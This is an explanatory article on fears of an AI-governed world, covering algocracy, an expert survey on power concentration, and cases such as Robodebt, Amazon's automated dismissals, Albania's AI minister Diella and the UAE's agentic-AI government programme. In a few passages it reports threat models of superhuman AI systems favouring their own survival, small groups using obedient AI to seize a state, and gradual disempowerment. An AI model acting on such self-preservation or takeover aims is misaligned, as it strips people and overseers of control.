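# Concerns about large technology companies and governments seeking to build an AI-governed world

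## The worry and the argument behind it

An AI-governed world is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make, apply or enforce many of the rules and decisions that bind people, such as who gets a loan, a visa or a visit from the police. Some scholars call this algocracy. Many people fear that large technology companies and governments are building such a world, and that very few people will control its systems. The director Tonje Hessen Schei asked in the 2019 documentary *iHuman* whether algorithms from big technology companies, governments and the military industry already govern us. In an interview for Business Doc Europe's article *iHuman* (2019), Schei, who had spent almost five years among AI developers, said that power in the field lay with "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men". Schei added that these men were part of a race between nations such as the United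 States and China.

The film came out three years before ChatGPT, and much of it is about facial recognition and the algorithms that stir up conflict online. AI can do much more now. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms.

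### Models, computing and suppliers

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a scanned form, into an output, such as an answer or a recommended decision. Developers produce the file through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to fit vast amounts of text, images and other data. People call a model an AI agent when it carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system.

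Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Few organisations own enough, so most rent it over the internet from a cloud provider, the largest being Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some developers keep the model's file private and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish the file, so anyone can download the model and run it without the maker's permission. These models are called open-weight, because the numbers in the file are known as weights.

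Suppose a city's housing office uses AI to rank applications for flats. A clerk uses an application that sends each file to a model running on chips in a data centre. Three different firms could supply the application, the model and the chips, but the office could also buy them all from one company, such as Google, which rents out computing, makes the Gemini models and sells office software with Gemini built in. The office would then depend on that company for the tool's price, behaviour and continued availability. An open-weight model would reduce this dependence somewhat, since its maker could neither withdraw it nor alter it remotely, but the office would still need chips to run it on.

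Separate firms may also have financial ties. *Artificial Power*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The US government also wants to sell every layer of the technology abroad, from the chips to the application. At a Harvard panel that Meg Foley Yoder wrote up, the philosopher Mathias Risse named the export of this "American full-stack AI technology" as one of three pillars of Washington's AI Action Plan. A ministry abroad that bought it would depend on the United States as well as on a company.

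### Who holds the worry

Critics of the technology industry start with who owns AI. The AI Now Institute says AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It traces this to about 2012, when researchers found that existing algorithms improved considerably with more data and computing power. The companies that already had both also moved quickly to hire the talent. The institute complains that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", with employers, banks and police forces applying it to people who often cannot see it, opt out or get mistakes corrected. It objects to this whether or not the technology works well, and adds that the technology often doesn't. That last claim no longer holds up well as a generalization, given what models can now do in software, but the complaint about who uses AI on whom doesn't depend on it.

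Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, uses that term for the business of extracting records of people's behaviour on a massive scale and treating them as a company's property. She wants to abolish the practice, while others would regulate it. She told the Harvard panel that democracies had surrendered "the information space to the private sector". According to Yoder, she also said that the share of humanity living in democracies fell from 51 per cent in 2004 to 28 per cent in 2024, and called this "causality". The figures do not show that surveillance capitalism caused the decline, because much else that might weaken a democracy also grew over those twenty years.

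AI safety researchers worry less about today's products than about what far more capable systems would do, or would let someone do. In one version, the machines rule. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, warned in *iHuman* that if developers did not correctly build the first systems that surpass humans on the first attempt, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. In another version, the machines obey, and a small group uses them to take over a state. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third version, in which no one sets out to remove people's power. In its account, economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent, which is why strikes, boycotts and votes have force. If AI can stand in for people, those checks weaken.

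Opponents of technocracy, meaning government by technical experts, object to the kind of rule as much as to the rulers. The historian Jill Lepore fears what she calls the artificial state, which she defines as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured ..." (quoted in Szalai's 2026 review of her book). She argues that it displaces government by consent. Pope Leo XIV takes up a related theme in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) signed in May 2026. According to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026), he repeatedly attacked the concentration of power and data in so few private hands and called for regulation from outside the industry. In a passage quoted by Global Sisters Report, Leo wrote that technology is "never neutral" because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. People in different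 political camps share the worry. *Tech CEO warns centralized AI power could lead to 'counterfeit' humans* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the executive John Johnson warned on Fox Business of technocrats who could use machines that imitate humans to control society. He proposed spreading AI infrastructure beyond Silicon Valley, partly to compete with China.

Some of the people who build the systems say much the same. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies are a risk because they control large data centres, train frontier models (the most capable of their time) and could use their products to "brainwash" their users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later, Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) reported Amodei's unease at how power in the industry had concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

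In his June essay, Amodei goes further and worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He describes how a government could use an automated drone army to carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and software to infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. For companies, he recalls the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, when firms grew strong enough to capture the state or act like one. He wants checks on both, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and more separation of powers inside AI companies than private firms usually have.

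The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* countered that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. The suspicion has some basis. In his essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, which an established company can bear more easily than a new one, and for a coalition of democracies that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries. Both policies might leave control of AI in fewer hands. Still, a commercial motive would not make his warning false, and the warning applies to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

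### Why the worry needs no secret plan

The critics above mostly do not claim, as some people with similar concerns do, that companies and governments are carrying out one coordinated, hidden plan to put machines in charge. In NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), when the interviewer suggested that the artificial state was intentional, Lepore answered "not exactly" and said that most of it had happened by accident. Her example was opinion polling, which moved from the doorstep to the telephone because that was more efficient, and the change did no harm. She does blame executives for what came later, when by her account they saw at least some of the damage and carried on, but that is a charge of recklessness and does not depend on a secret plan.

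Zuboff's evidence is also public. She traces the principle that the private sector must lead from a 1997 White House paper to recent executive orders. The supposed conspirators also quarrel. PBS noted that when the Pope presented his encyclical, with a co-founder of Anthropic among the speakers, the company was in a legal battle with the Trump administration over access to its technology. Rivals can still push in the same direction because each fears falling behind the others, but competition explains this without a secret agreement.

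### How experts rank the risk

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the fullest recent measure of how seriously specialists take concentrated power. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Eighty said they knew about "power centralization", which covers both the concentration of power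 among those who own or have access to powerful AI and the unfair sharing of its benefits.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

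The differences in severity are too small to mean anything, but the last column is more informative. The experts judged that practical measures would cut the danger from competitive racing by more than half, and the danger from centralised power by rather less. One explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits", so their advantage keeps growing. Another, from an AI start-up, recalled having trouble renting chips because the main cloud providers favoured their existing large clients. The panel also judged the providers of computing, cloud services and data to be the least exposed to most of the 24 risks, but agreed that ordinary users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

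The 18 per cent figure covers several kinds of catastrophe, not just dictatorship. "Catastrophic" could mean global democratic collapse, authoritarian lock-in (a tyranny that has become very hard to reverse), more than a million deaths, or losses above 100 billion dollars, and different experts may have had different disasters in mind. The statistical interval is 12 to 25 per cent. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. It seems safer to treat the figure as a measure of concern. The experts' concern also showed in a simpler question that all of them could answer, whatever their field. In response, 23.5 per cent put power centralisation among their three greatest worries, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

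### The argument in six premises

The critics share a general argument, though they disagree about who is to blame and what the remedy is, and some of them would not endorse every step below.

1. Binding decisions are passing to AI systems. The claim concerns decisions that people have to live with, about benefits, credit, policing or war, and it is stronger than the claim that officials now take advice from software.
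2. Companies and governments want this, or competition pushes them towards it. Nobody has to want the whole result.
3. Few actors control the systems, whether through the models, the compute or the law.
4. Those actors can turn control of the systems into power over people. Selling a popular product is not yet ruling anyone, so there has to be a route from one to the other, for instance through surveillance, force or dependence.
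5. The result would be hard to undo.
6. It would be wrong even if the people in control used their power well.

If all six are true, people have strong reason to stop or redirect the movement towards an AI-governed world while they still can.

Someone who rejects one premise may still worry, but about something different. If open-weight models gave everyone access to equally good systems, algorithms might still make the decisions, but no small group would rule through them. If owning AI gave companies no way to rule people, the dominance of a few companies would be a matter for competition law. If societies could easily reverse course, they could try governing with AI and see how it works, as they do with most new technology.

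No survey of harms could establish the premise about wrongness, that good government by machine would wrong the people who live under it. Evidence can bear on the other five premises, and the experts' ratings bear on some of them. Lepore's appeal to consent depends on the premise about wrongness. Without it, the objection is only to the wrong people being in charge, and a competent and kind controller would resolve it.

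## What it means for AI to govern

The first premise is that binding decisions are passing to AI systems. Checking it requires defining what governing is and how much of a decision software must produce before the software, rather than the official using it, counts as governing.

Governing means making rules for other people, applying them to particular cases and enforcing them. In most states a parliament, a benefits office and a bailiff do these jobs separately, but one computer system can do all of them.

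Applying rules is the easiest part of governing to automate. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for six months, seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and could get a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to. In 2020 the government agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars to about 373,000 people. The software relied on simple division and was hardly AI, but it produced binding decisions about hundreds of thousands of people.

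Software can also make rules. When a bank trains a model on its past loans, the model might pick up a pattern that requires a higher income from applicants with a short job history and two recent changes of address. That pattern becomes a lending rule, though nobody wrote it down. Some governments also want AI to help write laws. The United Arab Emirates set up an office in 2025 to use AI in drafting and revising them.

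In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the book behind the slogan "code is law", the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explained how software enforces rules. He listed four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way people's surroundings are built. A speed limit is law, for example, while a speed bump is architecture. Online, the architecture is code, so whoever writes the code regulates the people who use it. A driver rushing someone to hospital can break the speed limit and explain it to a judge afterwards. Code can make the forbidden act impossible, so nobody can break the rule first and justify it later. Lessig meant the slogan as a warning, and wrote in 2006 that government and commerce were pushing towards "an architecture that will perfect control".

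### Algocracy and algorithmic regulation

The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the idea of algocracy in *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers in India who worked for American companies without leaving home. Bureaucracies coordinate people through rules and supervisors, and markets do it through prices. Aneesh thought that neither fully explained how these programmers' work was coordinated, and pointed to the software they worked in, which allowed some actions and blocked others. Software can similarly stop a bank clerk from entering a withdrawal above a certain sum, whether or not the clerk knows the rule, agrees with it or fears a manager. In this original sense, algocracy is a way of organising work that requires neither intelligent machines nor a state.

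The philosopher John Danaher applied the word to politics in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used it for systems of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people interact with one another, with the relevant data and with the public affected by the decisions. A system with many officials can still fit this definition if software determines what they can see and do. Danaher worried most about algorithms too complex for people to understand, which he thought threatened the legitimacy of public decisions.

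"Algorithmic regulation" started as a proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who argued in a 2013 essay that laws should state goals, rights and limits, and that officials should constantly revise the detailed regulations beneath them, as programmers revise code. The method has four steps: agree on the outcome, measure in real time whether it is happening, let algorithms make adjustments as data arrive, and periodically check that the algorithms are working. Spam filters already operated much like this, as did ride-hailing apps, where passengers rate every trip and, in O'Reilly's words, "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated".

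The proposal lets people choose the goal, which is a safeguard. Its weakness is how it measures whether the goal is met. A star rating is meant to measure good service, but passengers may also mark a driver down for an accent or for the traffic. The algorithm will then remove that driver for reasons no legislature would have approved.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung's 2018 article, *Algorithmic regulation*, sorts regulation by software into eight kinds. It holds that any system of regulation sets a standard, monitors whether people meet it and acts to change their behaviour. Software can do each of these in two ways. The standard may stay fixed or adapt to new data, monitoring may detect what has happened or predict what will, and the system may respond automatically or only recommend a response to a person. A speed camera that triggers a fine combines a fixed standard, detection and an automatic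 response. A payment system that automatically freezes accounts when a regularly retrained model predicts fraud combines an adaptive standard, prediction and an automatic response, which leaves the least for a person to do.

### From advice to automatic decisions

Many systems fall somewhere between a simple tool and a machine that acts alone. In the mildest cases, officials use software for advice. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a program called ATLAS, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to scan more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans. It flagged about 124,000 of them, less than 1%, for immigration officers to review, since some might contain grounds for revoking citizenship. The officers make the decision, but the software has a good deal of influence over whom they look at.

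Some systems go further and make recommendations that people can overrule but rarely do. From 2014 Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year.

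A low rate like that could mean that clerks are approving the results without checking them, either because they are busy or because disagreeing with the computer takes more effort than agreeing. It could also mean that the recommendations were nearly always right, since good clerks would then rarely change them. Counting how many of the software's mistakes the clerks caught would help show which explanation is correct.

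European law has begun to treat some automated recommendations as decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the bank makes the final decision. Other systems leave people a smaller role. Robodebt, at its most automatic, sent out notices and involved a human only if the recipient complained.

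### Four tests

Four questions help to place a system on this scale.

1. Is the output binding? It is if it changes what someone may do, owes or receives unless someone steps in to stop it.
2. Can a human overrule it? That takes authority, but also enough time and information to use it.
3. Do humans in fact overrule it, especially when it is wrong?
4. Can the affected person go elsewhere?

An AI system governs in a matter when its output binds people and humans cannot or do not correct it. A system whose output binds nobody does not govern, however impressive it is. Being governed by a system matters less to people if they can leave. For example, a chess site with a harsh automatic moderator governs its players, but they can play on another site.

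A traffic light largely meets these tests. A red light binds drivers by law, police officers can override it but seldom do, and a driver who needs to cross the junction has no alternative. In this sense, machines have governed drivers for a century, and few people object. This is partly because the rule is public, simple and the same for everyone, engineers chose it and can be held accountable for it, and it normally delays people by a few minutes at most. If the first premise covered only machines like this, it would be true but uninteresting. It becomes worrying where software takes over judgments about individuals and makes them by rules those individuals cannot see.

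Whether a search ranking governs people depends on who they are. It does not bind the person searching, who can scroll down or try another search engine. But if Google's algorithm moves a small hotel's website from the first page to the fifth, the hotel may lose much of its trade, and switching to a search engine that its customers don't use would not help. Google's staff can intervene, but they could review only a small fraction of the rankings. Calling this "governing" is a stretch, because no rule forbids anyone to book the hotel, though it is understandable that the hotel's owner might use the word.

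### Amazon's automated management

Amazon's management of its workers is a harder case, because workers can lose their jobs. In 2019 the journalist Colin Lecher published a letter in The Verge that Amazon's lawyers had sent to a US labour agency. The lawyers wrote that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one warehouse in Baltimore for low productivity. The company replied that supervisors could override the system, denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone, and said that workers first received coaching and training.

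The letter and the reply are compatible, because software can write a dismissal that a manager has the power to cancel but delivers anyway. Knowing how often managers cancel dismissals would settle the case, but the figure of 300 doesn't show this.

A later dispute concerned how Amazon sets its standard. California law requires employers to give workers their quotas in writing, and in 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and instead judged individuals over a long period, in relation to the performance of the whole site's team. This sounds more humane, and in one respect it may be, but it is also what Yeung would call an adaptive standard. Workers cannot know in advance what pace will be enough, because that depends on how fast everyone else works.

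Amazon's Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars as contractors, deal with software even more directly. An app offers them shifts and rates their work. In 2021, Spencer Soper of Bloomberg interviewed fifteen of them, including four who said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them through its largely automated system. Drivers had ten days to appeal, and those who lost could pay $200 to go to arbitration. The company said it investigated every appeal and called such complaints anecdotal. Amazon is right that they are anecdotal, because fifteen interviews can't show how often the system errs.

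On this evidence, Amazon's software comes close to governing. Its output can end someone's job, and workers may only be able to dispute it afterward. They can quit, an option people don't have with a welfare agency, but quitting is harder in a town where the warehouse is the main employer. The figures are some years old and leave out the most important one, which is how often managers reject the software's output.

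### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than Amazon in what it calls its software, giving a chatbot named Diella ("sun") the rank of cabinet minister. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's public services website, where it appears as a woman in traditional dress. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with OpenAI technology supplied through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to anticor.world (2025).

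On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services for the state. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described the main duty as overseeing tenders and assessing each bid independently. AP reported Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption", and anticor.world went further, saying that Diella would choose the winner of every one. College of Europe's *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe* describes an earlier plan of Rama's to build a procurement platform with Microsoft that would run fully on AI. The appeal is understandable in a country with a corruption problem, because a program has no relatives who might bid for contracts.

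Diella, Albania's AI minister, first appeared in parliament on two large screens. "I am not here to replace people but to help them," the avatar told lawmakers, according to Global Finance's *Albania*. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. An Albanian political scientist told Channels TV that there was no information about how Diella worked. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* borrowed the phrase "avatar democracy" to describe a simulation in which accountability becomes a performance.

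Prosecutors then investigated AKSHI, the agency that had built Albania's AI minister. On 16 December 2025, they announced charges against eight officials and businesspeople over at least twelve tenders that they believe a criminal network rigged, according to Wikipedia's *AKSHI public procurement scandal*. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the alleged kickbacks included cash in wine boxes, and that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI tenders. By August 2026, they had not indicted any of the accused.

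Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with it. But the case weakens the idea of an incorruptible machine, since people still have to choose its data, write its instructions and hold the passwords. Tirana Times also notes that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. A New York Times report carried by Alfapress raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, an academic in the same report, was somewhat reassured that the government had not interfered with the investigation.

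Although Diella was a minister, it had decided very little by late 2026. According to the avatar's video message of 17 November, reported in JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), Diella had handled more than three million interactions with the public and helped issue over 160,000 officially sealed documents. A new version can take a request in ordinary language, open the right service and help prepare the document. This is useful clerical work, but none of the reported figures concerned the award of a contract.

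Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more generous assessment in December 2025. According to Charter97, they concluded that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they still found Albania's overall record against EU standards "problematic". Their praise is hard to reconcile with later statements by Albanian ministers, who in autumn 2026 were still describing the use of AI in procurement as something that had yet to happen.

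They were also unclear about timing. According to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the government's information agency, the economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj was aiming for autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, but the notice's headline has only "the coming autumn". On 7 October 2026 Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported Ibrahimaj as saying that use would begin within the autumn. Because that report has a firm date and leaves little room for another reading, the official target is best taken as autumn 2026. But on 10 November, in Paris, Rama still described procurement entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

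A week later Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* summed up the message as "everything passes through Diella", but the speech quoted in Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* was more modest. Rama said a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon handle a series of procurement processes. Losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and humans would still make the decisions.

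Diella therefore fails the first test, because its output on tenders, if it had produced any by then, bound nobody. This could change without any announcement. Companies that want to sell to the Albanian state must go through its procurement process, and if officials start signing whatever assessment the software produces, Diella will govern procurement even if the rules reserve the decisions for humans. How often officials disagree with it would help show whether this is happening.

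### Can a tool govern if someone owns it?

A sceptic may reply that none of these systems governs or ever could, because software has no will and holds no office. On this view, Amazon governs its warehouses and Rama's government governs Albania, each using software as a tool, and saying that the tool governs excuses its owners from responsibility.

The point about blame is right. The people who designed and defended Robodebt were responsible for the false debts it sent out, and blaming the program would have been absurd. But the first premise is about where decisions get made, and someone can answer for a decision without making it. A government that appoints judges may answer for the courts as a whole, but the judges still decide the cases. Similarly, the owner of a system can control it without controlling what happens to each person. An executive who approves a productivity target, for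 example, may never learn which workers the software picked out, or why.

The size of that gap varies. When an official reads the file and makes up their own mind, the sceptic is right, and the software is a tool like any other. When nobody reviews a decision until someone complains, the owner can still change the system but no longer makes the individual decisions. The wider worry about concentrated power depends on the owners both keeping control and delegating decisions, because control keeps power in a few hands, and delegation lets those few rule far more people than they could if they had to decide every case themselves.

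## Whether anyone is seeking an AI-governed world

The second premise is that companies and governments want an AI-governed world or that competition pushes them towards one. Whether it holds depends on what counts as seeking such a world, because an owner may hand decisions to software just to save money, without intending to change how people are ruled.

### Four things "seeking" can mean

Suppose that in ten years software decides who gets housing benefit in some city, and no official looks at the cases. The mayor and a software company might have agreed on this privately and told the public something else. The mayor might have campaigned on it openly. The company might have wanted a contract and the mayor a smaller wage bill, with neither caring much who made the decisions. Or the city might have bought a tool to advise its clerks, who gradually stopped disagreeing with it as their caseloads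 grew.

Technology companies do sometimes collude, and investigators can prove it because secret plans leave emails and witnesses. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google and four other companies of agreeing not to poach one another's staff, and a later lawsuit brought out emails in which Steve Jobs asked Google to stop recruiting from Apple. Nobody has produced similar evidence of a plan to put AI in charge of governments. This makes a large plan less likely, because dozens of rival companies and states would struggle to keep it secret, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

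Speeches, budgets and deadlines are evidence of a declared aim, but they need checking against what happens afterwards. Politicians announce more than they carry out, and "using AI" can mean anything from correcting spelling to deciding an asylum claim. Separate aims can be seen in price lists, contracts and savings targets, each of which makes sense without the others.

Drift is the hardest to document because it happens without a formal decision that would leave a record. A possible sign is that clerks reject a smaller share of the software's recommendations even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions without anyone seizing power, would be drift on the largest scale.

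### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to declaring the aim. On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. The purpose, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, was "autonomous execution and decision-making". Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that "AI is no longer a tool".

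In the same announcement, however, Sheikh Mohammed called AI an "executive partner to support decisions" and promised that people would come first. Officials continued to describe the agents as both advisers and decision-makers. In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* described models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", while Sheikh Mohammed stressed that government teams were leading the change. By August the programme had a guiding principle, "human leads, AI enables", according to a report on a workshop for more than 100 federal officials in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

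Whatever the officials mean, they have good reason to hurry, because the government is assessing ministers and directors general on how readily and how fast they adopt the new system. A minister who holds an AI agent back for six more months of testing may look worse than one who releases it early. Voters can do little to slow adoption, since the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, and its Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, is only advisory.

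The first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, appeared on 20 May at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes modest roles for them. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, the tax agent helps check data and review taxes, and the customer service agent finds information quickly for staff. The descriptions don't give any agent the final decision on a contract or a tax bill.

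In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs gave each federal entity 90 days to complete what Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* called "a full agentic AI service launch". But the schedule only required each entity to choose a service, design it and plan its implementation, so an entity could apparently meet the deadline before any member of the public had used the service. The priority areas were mostly office work, such as human resources and facilities management, but also included legislative affairs and internal audit.

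In September ministers also approved an AI system to advise the cabinet. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes its 32 assistants, which analyse policies and laws, assess their likely effects, look at what other countries do, make recommendations and check whether officials have carried out the cabinet's decisions. Ministers can ignore the advice, but it concerns rules for everyone, whereas a mistake by the tax agent might affect one company.

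On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI, along with a platform called FedAI. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), federal bodies will build and run their agents on FedAI, share the ones that work and connect through a single National AI Gateway. The strategy has several targets besides the 50 per cent:

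- train 80,000 federal employees;
- cut the time that government operations and the development of strategies take by at least half;
- keep at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure;
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent.

The last target is hard to interpret. An office that gets 95 cases in 100 right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, so the government may mean that it wants 90 per cent fewer errors.

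The public will mostly encounter the programme through Mira, an assistant due in March 2027 that will let people request government services in their own words. The cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect its services to Mira. Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) called it the "unified and exclusive" platform for those services. If "exclusive" is accurate, a resident whose request Mira keeps misinterpreting will have nowhere else to apply, even if an official makes the final decision.

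Two days after the cabinet meeting, the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, quoted Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, as saying the goal was "to integrate AI into everyday government operations". Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) named Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM and Oracle among the partners, along with the Emirati companies e& and Arabic.AI. The government had not published the full list as of 29 November, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, listed nine companies that will train federal staff, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Some of the companies training officials to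 use the technology will therefore also be supplying it, and so have a commercial interest in how widely officials use it.

In October the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, discussed one safeguard, a "control tower" that follows the agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reported that both AI systems and human reviewers would audit the agents continuously. How much these safeguards protect people depends on whether the human reviewers can stop an agent and have time to look at what it does. If AI does nearly all the auditing, the government will have delegated much of the oversight to AI along with the work.

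By the end of November 2026, the UAE had launched four agents, approved an adviser for the cabinet and a first set of AI-powered services, and set up a platform and a training programme. It had until April 2028 to do the rest. The official announcements include the numbers of agents, partners and trainees, but not the number of binding decisions the agents make without an official, which is the figure that matters for the first premise.

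The 50 per cent target is also open to interpretation. In April it referred to autonomous decision-making, but by November to moving operations "to models supported by Agentic AI". The UAE could reach the target with officials still deciding every case if a visa renewal counts as transformed once an agent fills in the form. If the agent must also make the decision, the programme would be one of the largest transfers of binding decisions to software that any state has attempted.

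The UAE has therefore declared that it wants AI to do a great deal of governing, though its rulers have shown no wish to let AI replace them. "Human leads, AI enables" may be sincere, since a ruler can set the goals and keep the power to switch the system off while AI agents decide individual cases.

### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

Other large states are promoting AI in administration without specifying how much of government to hand over to it. China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy sets society-wide adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also calls for government services that identify what people need and process their requests intelligently from start to finish. Two months later, Chinese regulators issued guidance that gave large models an assisting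 role in government offices and warned that they tend to generate false information.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to give frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or similarly serious effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, keep humans overseeing them and offer a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum therefore allows software to be the main basis for a binding decision, with rules meant to make that safer.

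In Britain, Keir Starmer said in March 2025, as prime minister, that nobody in government should spend substantial time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. The government's *AI Playbook*, published a month earlier, tells officials to keep "meaningful human control at the right stages". Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the general restriction on important decisions made entirely by machine. People can still demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Unlike most of the UAE's announcements, the act changes what organisations may legally leave to software, though it does not claim to transform government.

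These governments mainly want cheaper and faster services, but they also worry about falling behind. Al Olama warned at the May retreat that governments slow to adopt agentic AI risked "a widening capability gap". A government can have that worry without wanting an AI-governed society.

### What companies sell and say

In August and September 2025, the largest suppliers offered the US government cheap deals. OpenAI charged federal agencies $1 each for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, and Google charged 47 cents for its Gemini models. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant free for a year to agencies that already had its most expensive office licence. Amazon offered up to $1 billion in credits for its cloud services. In November, it said it would also spend up to $50 billion on data centres for American government customers.

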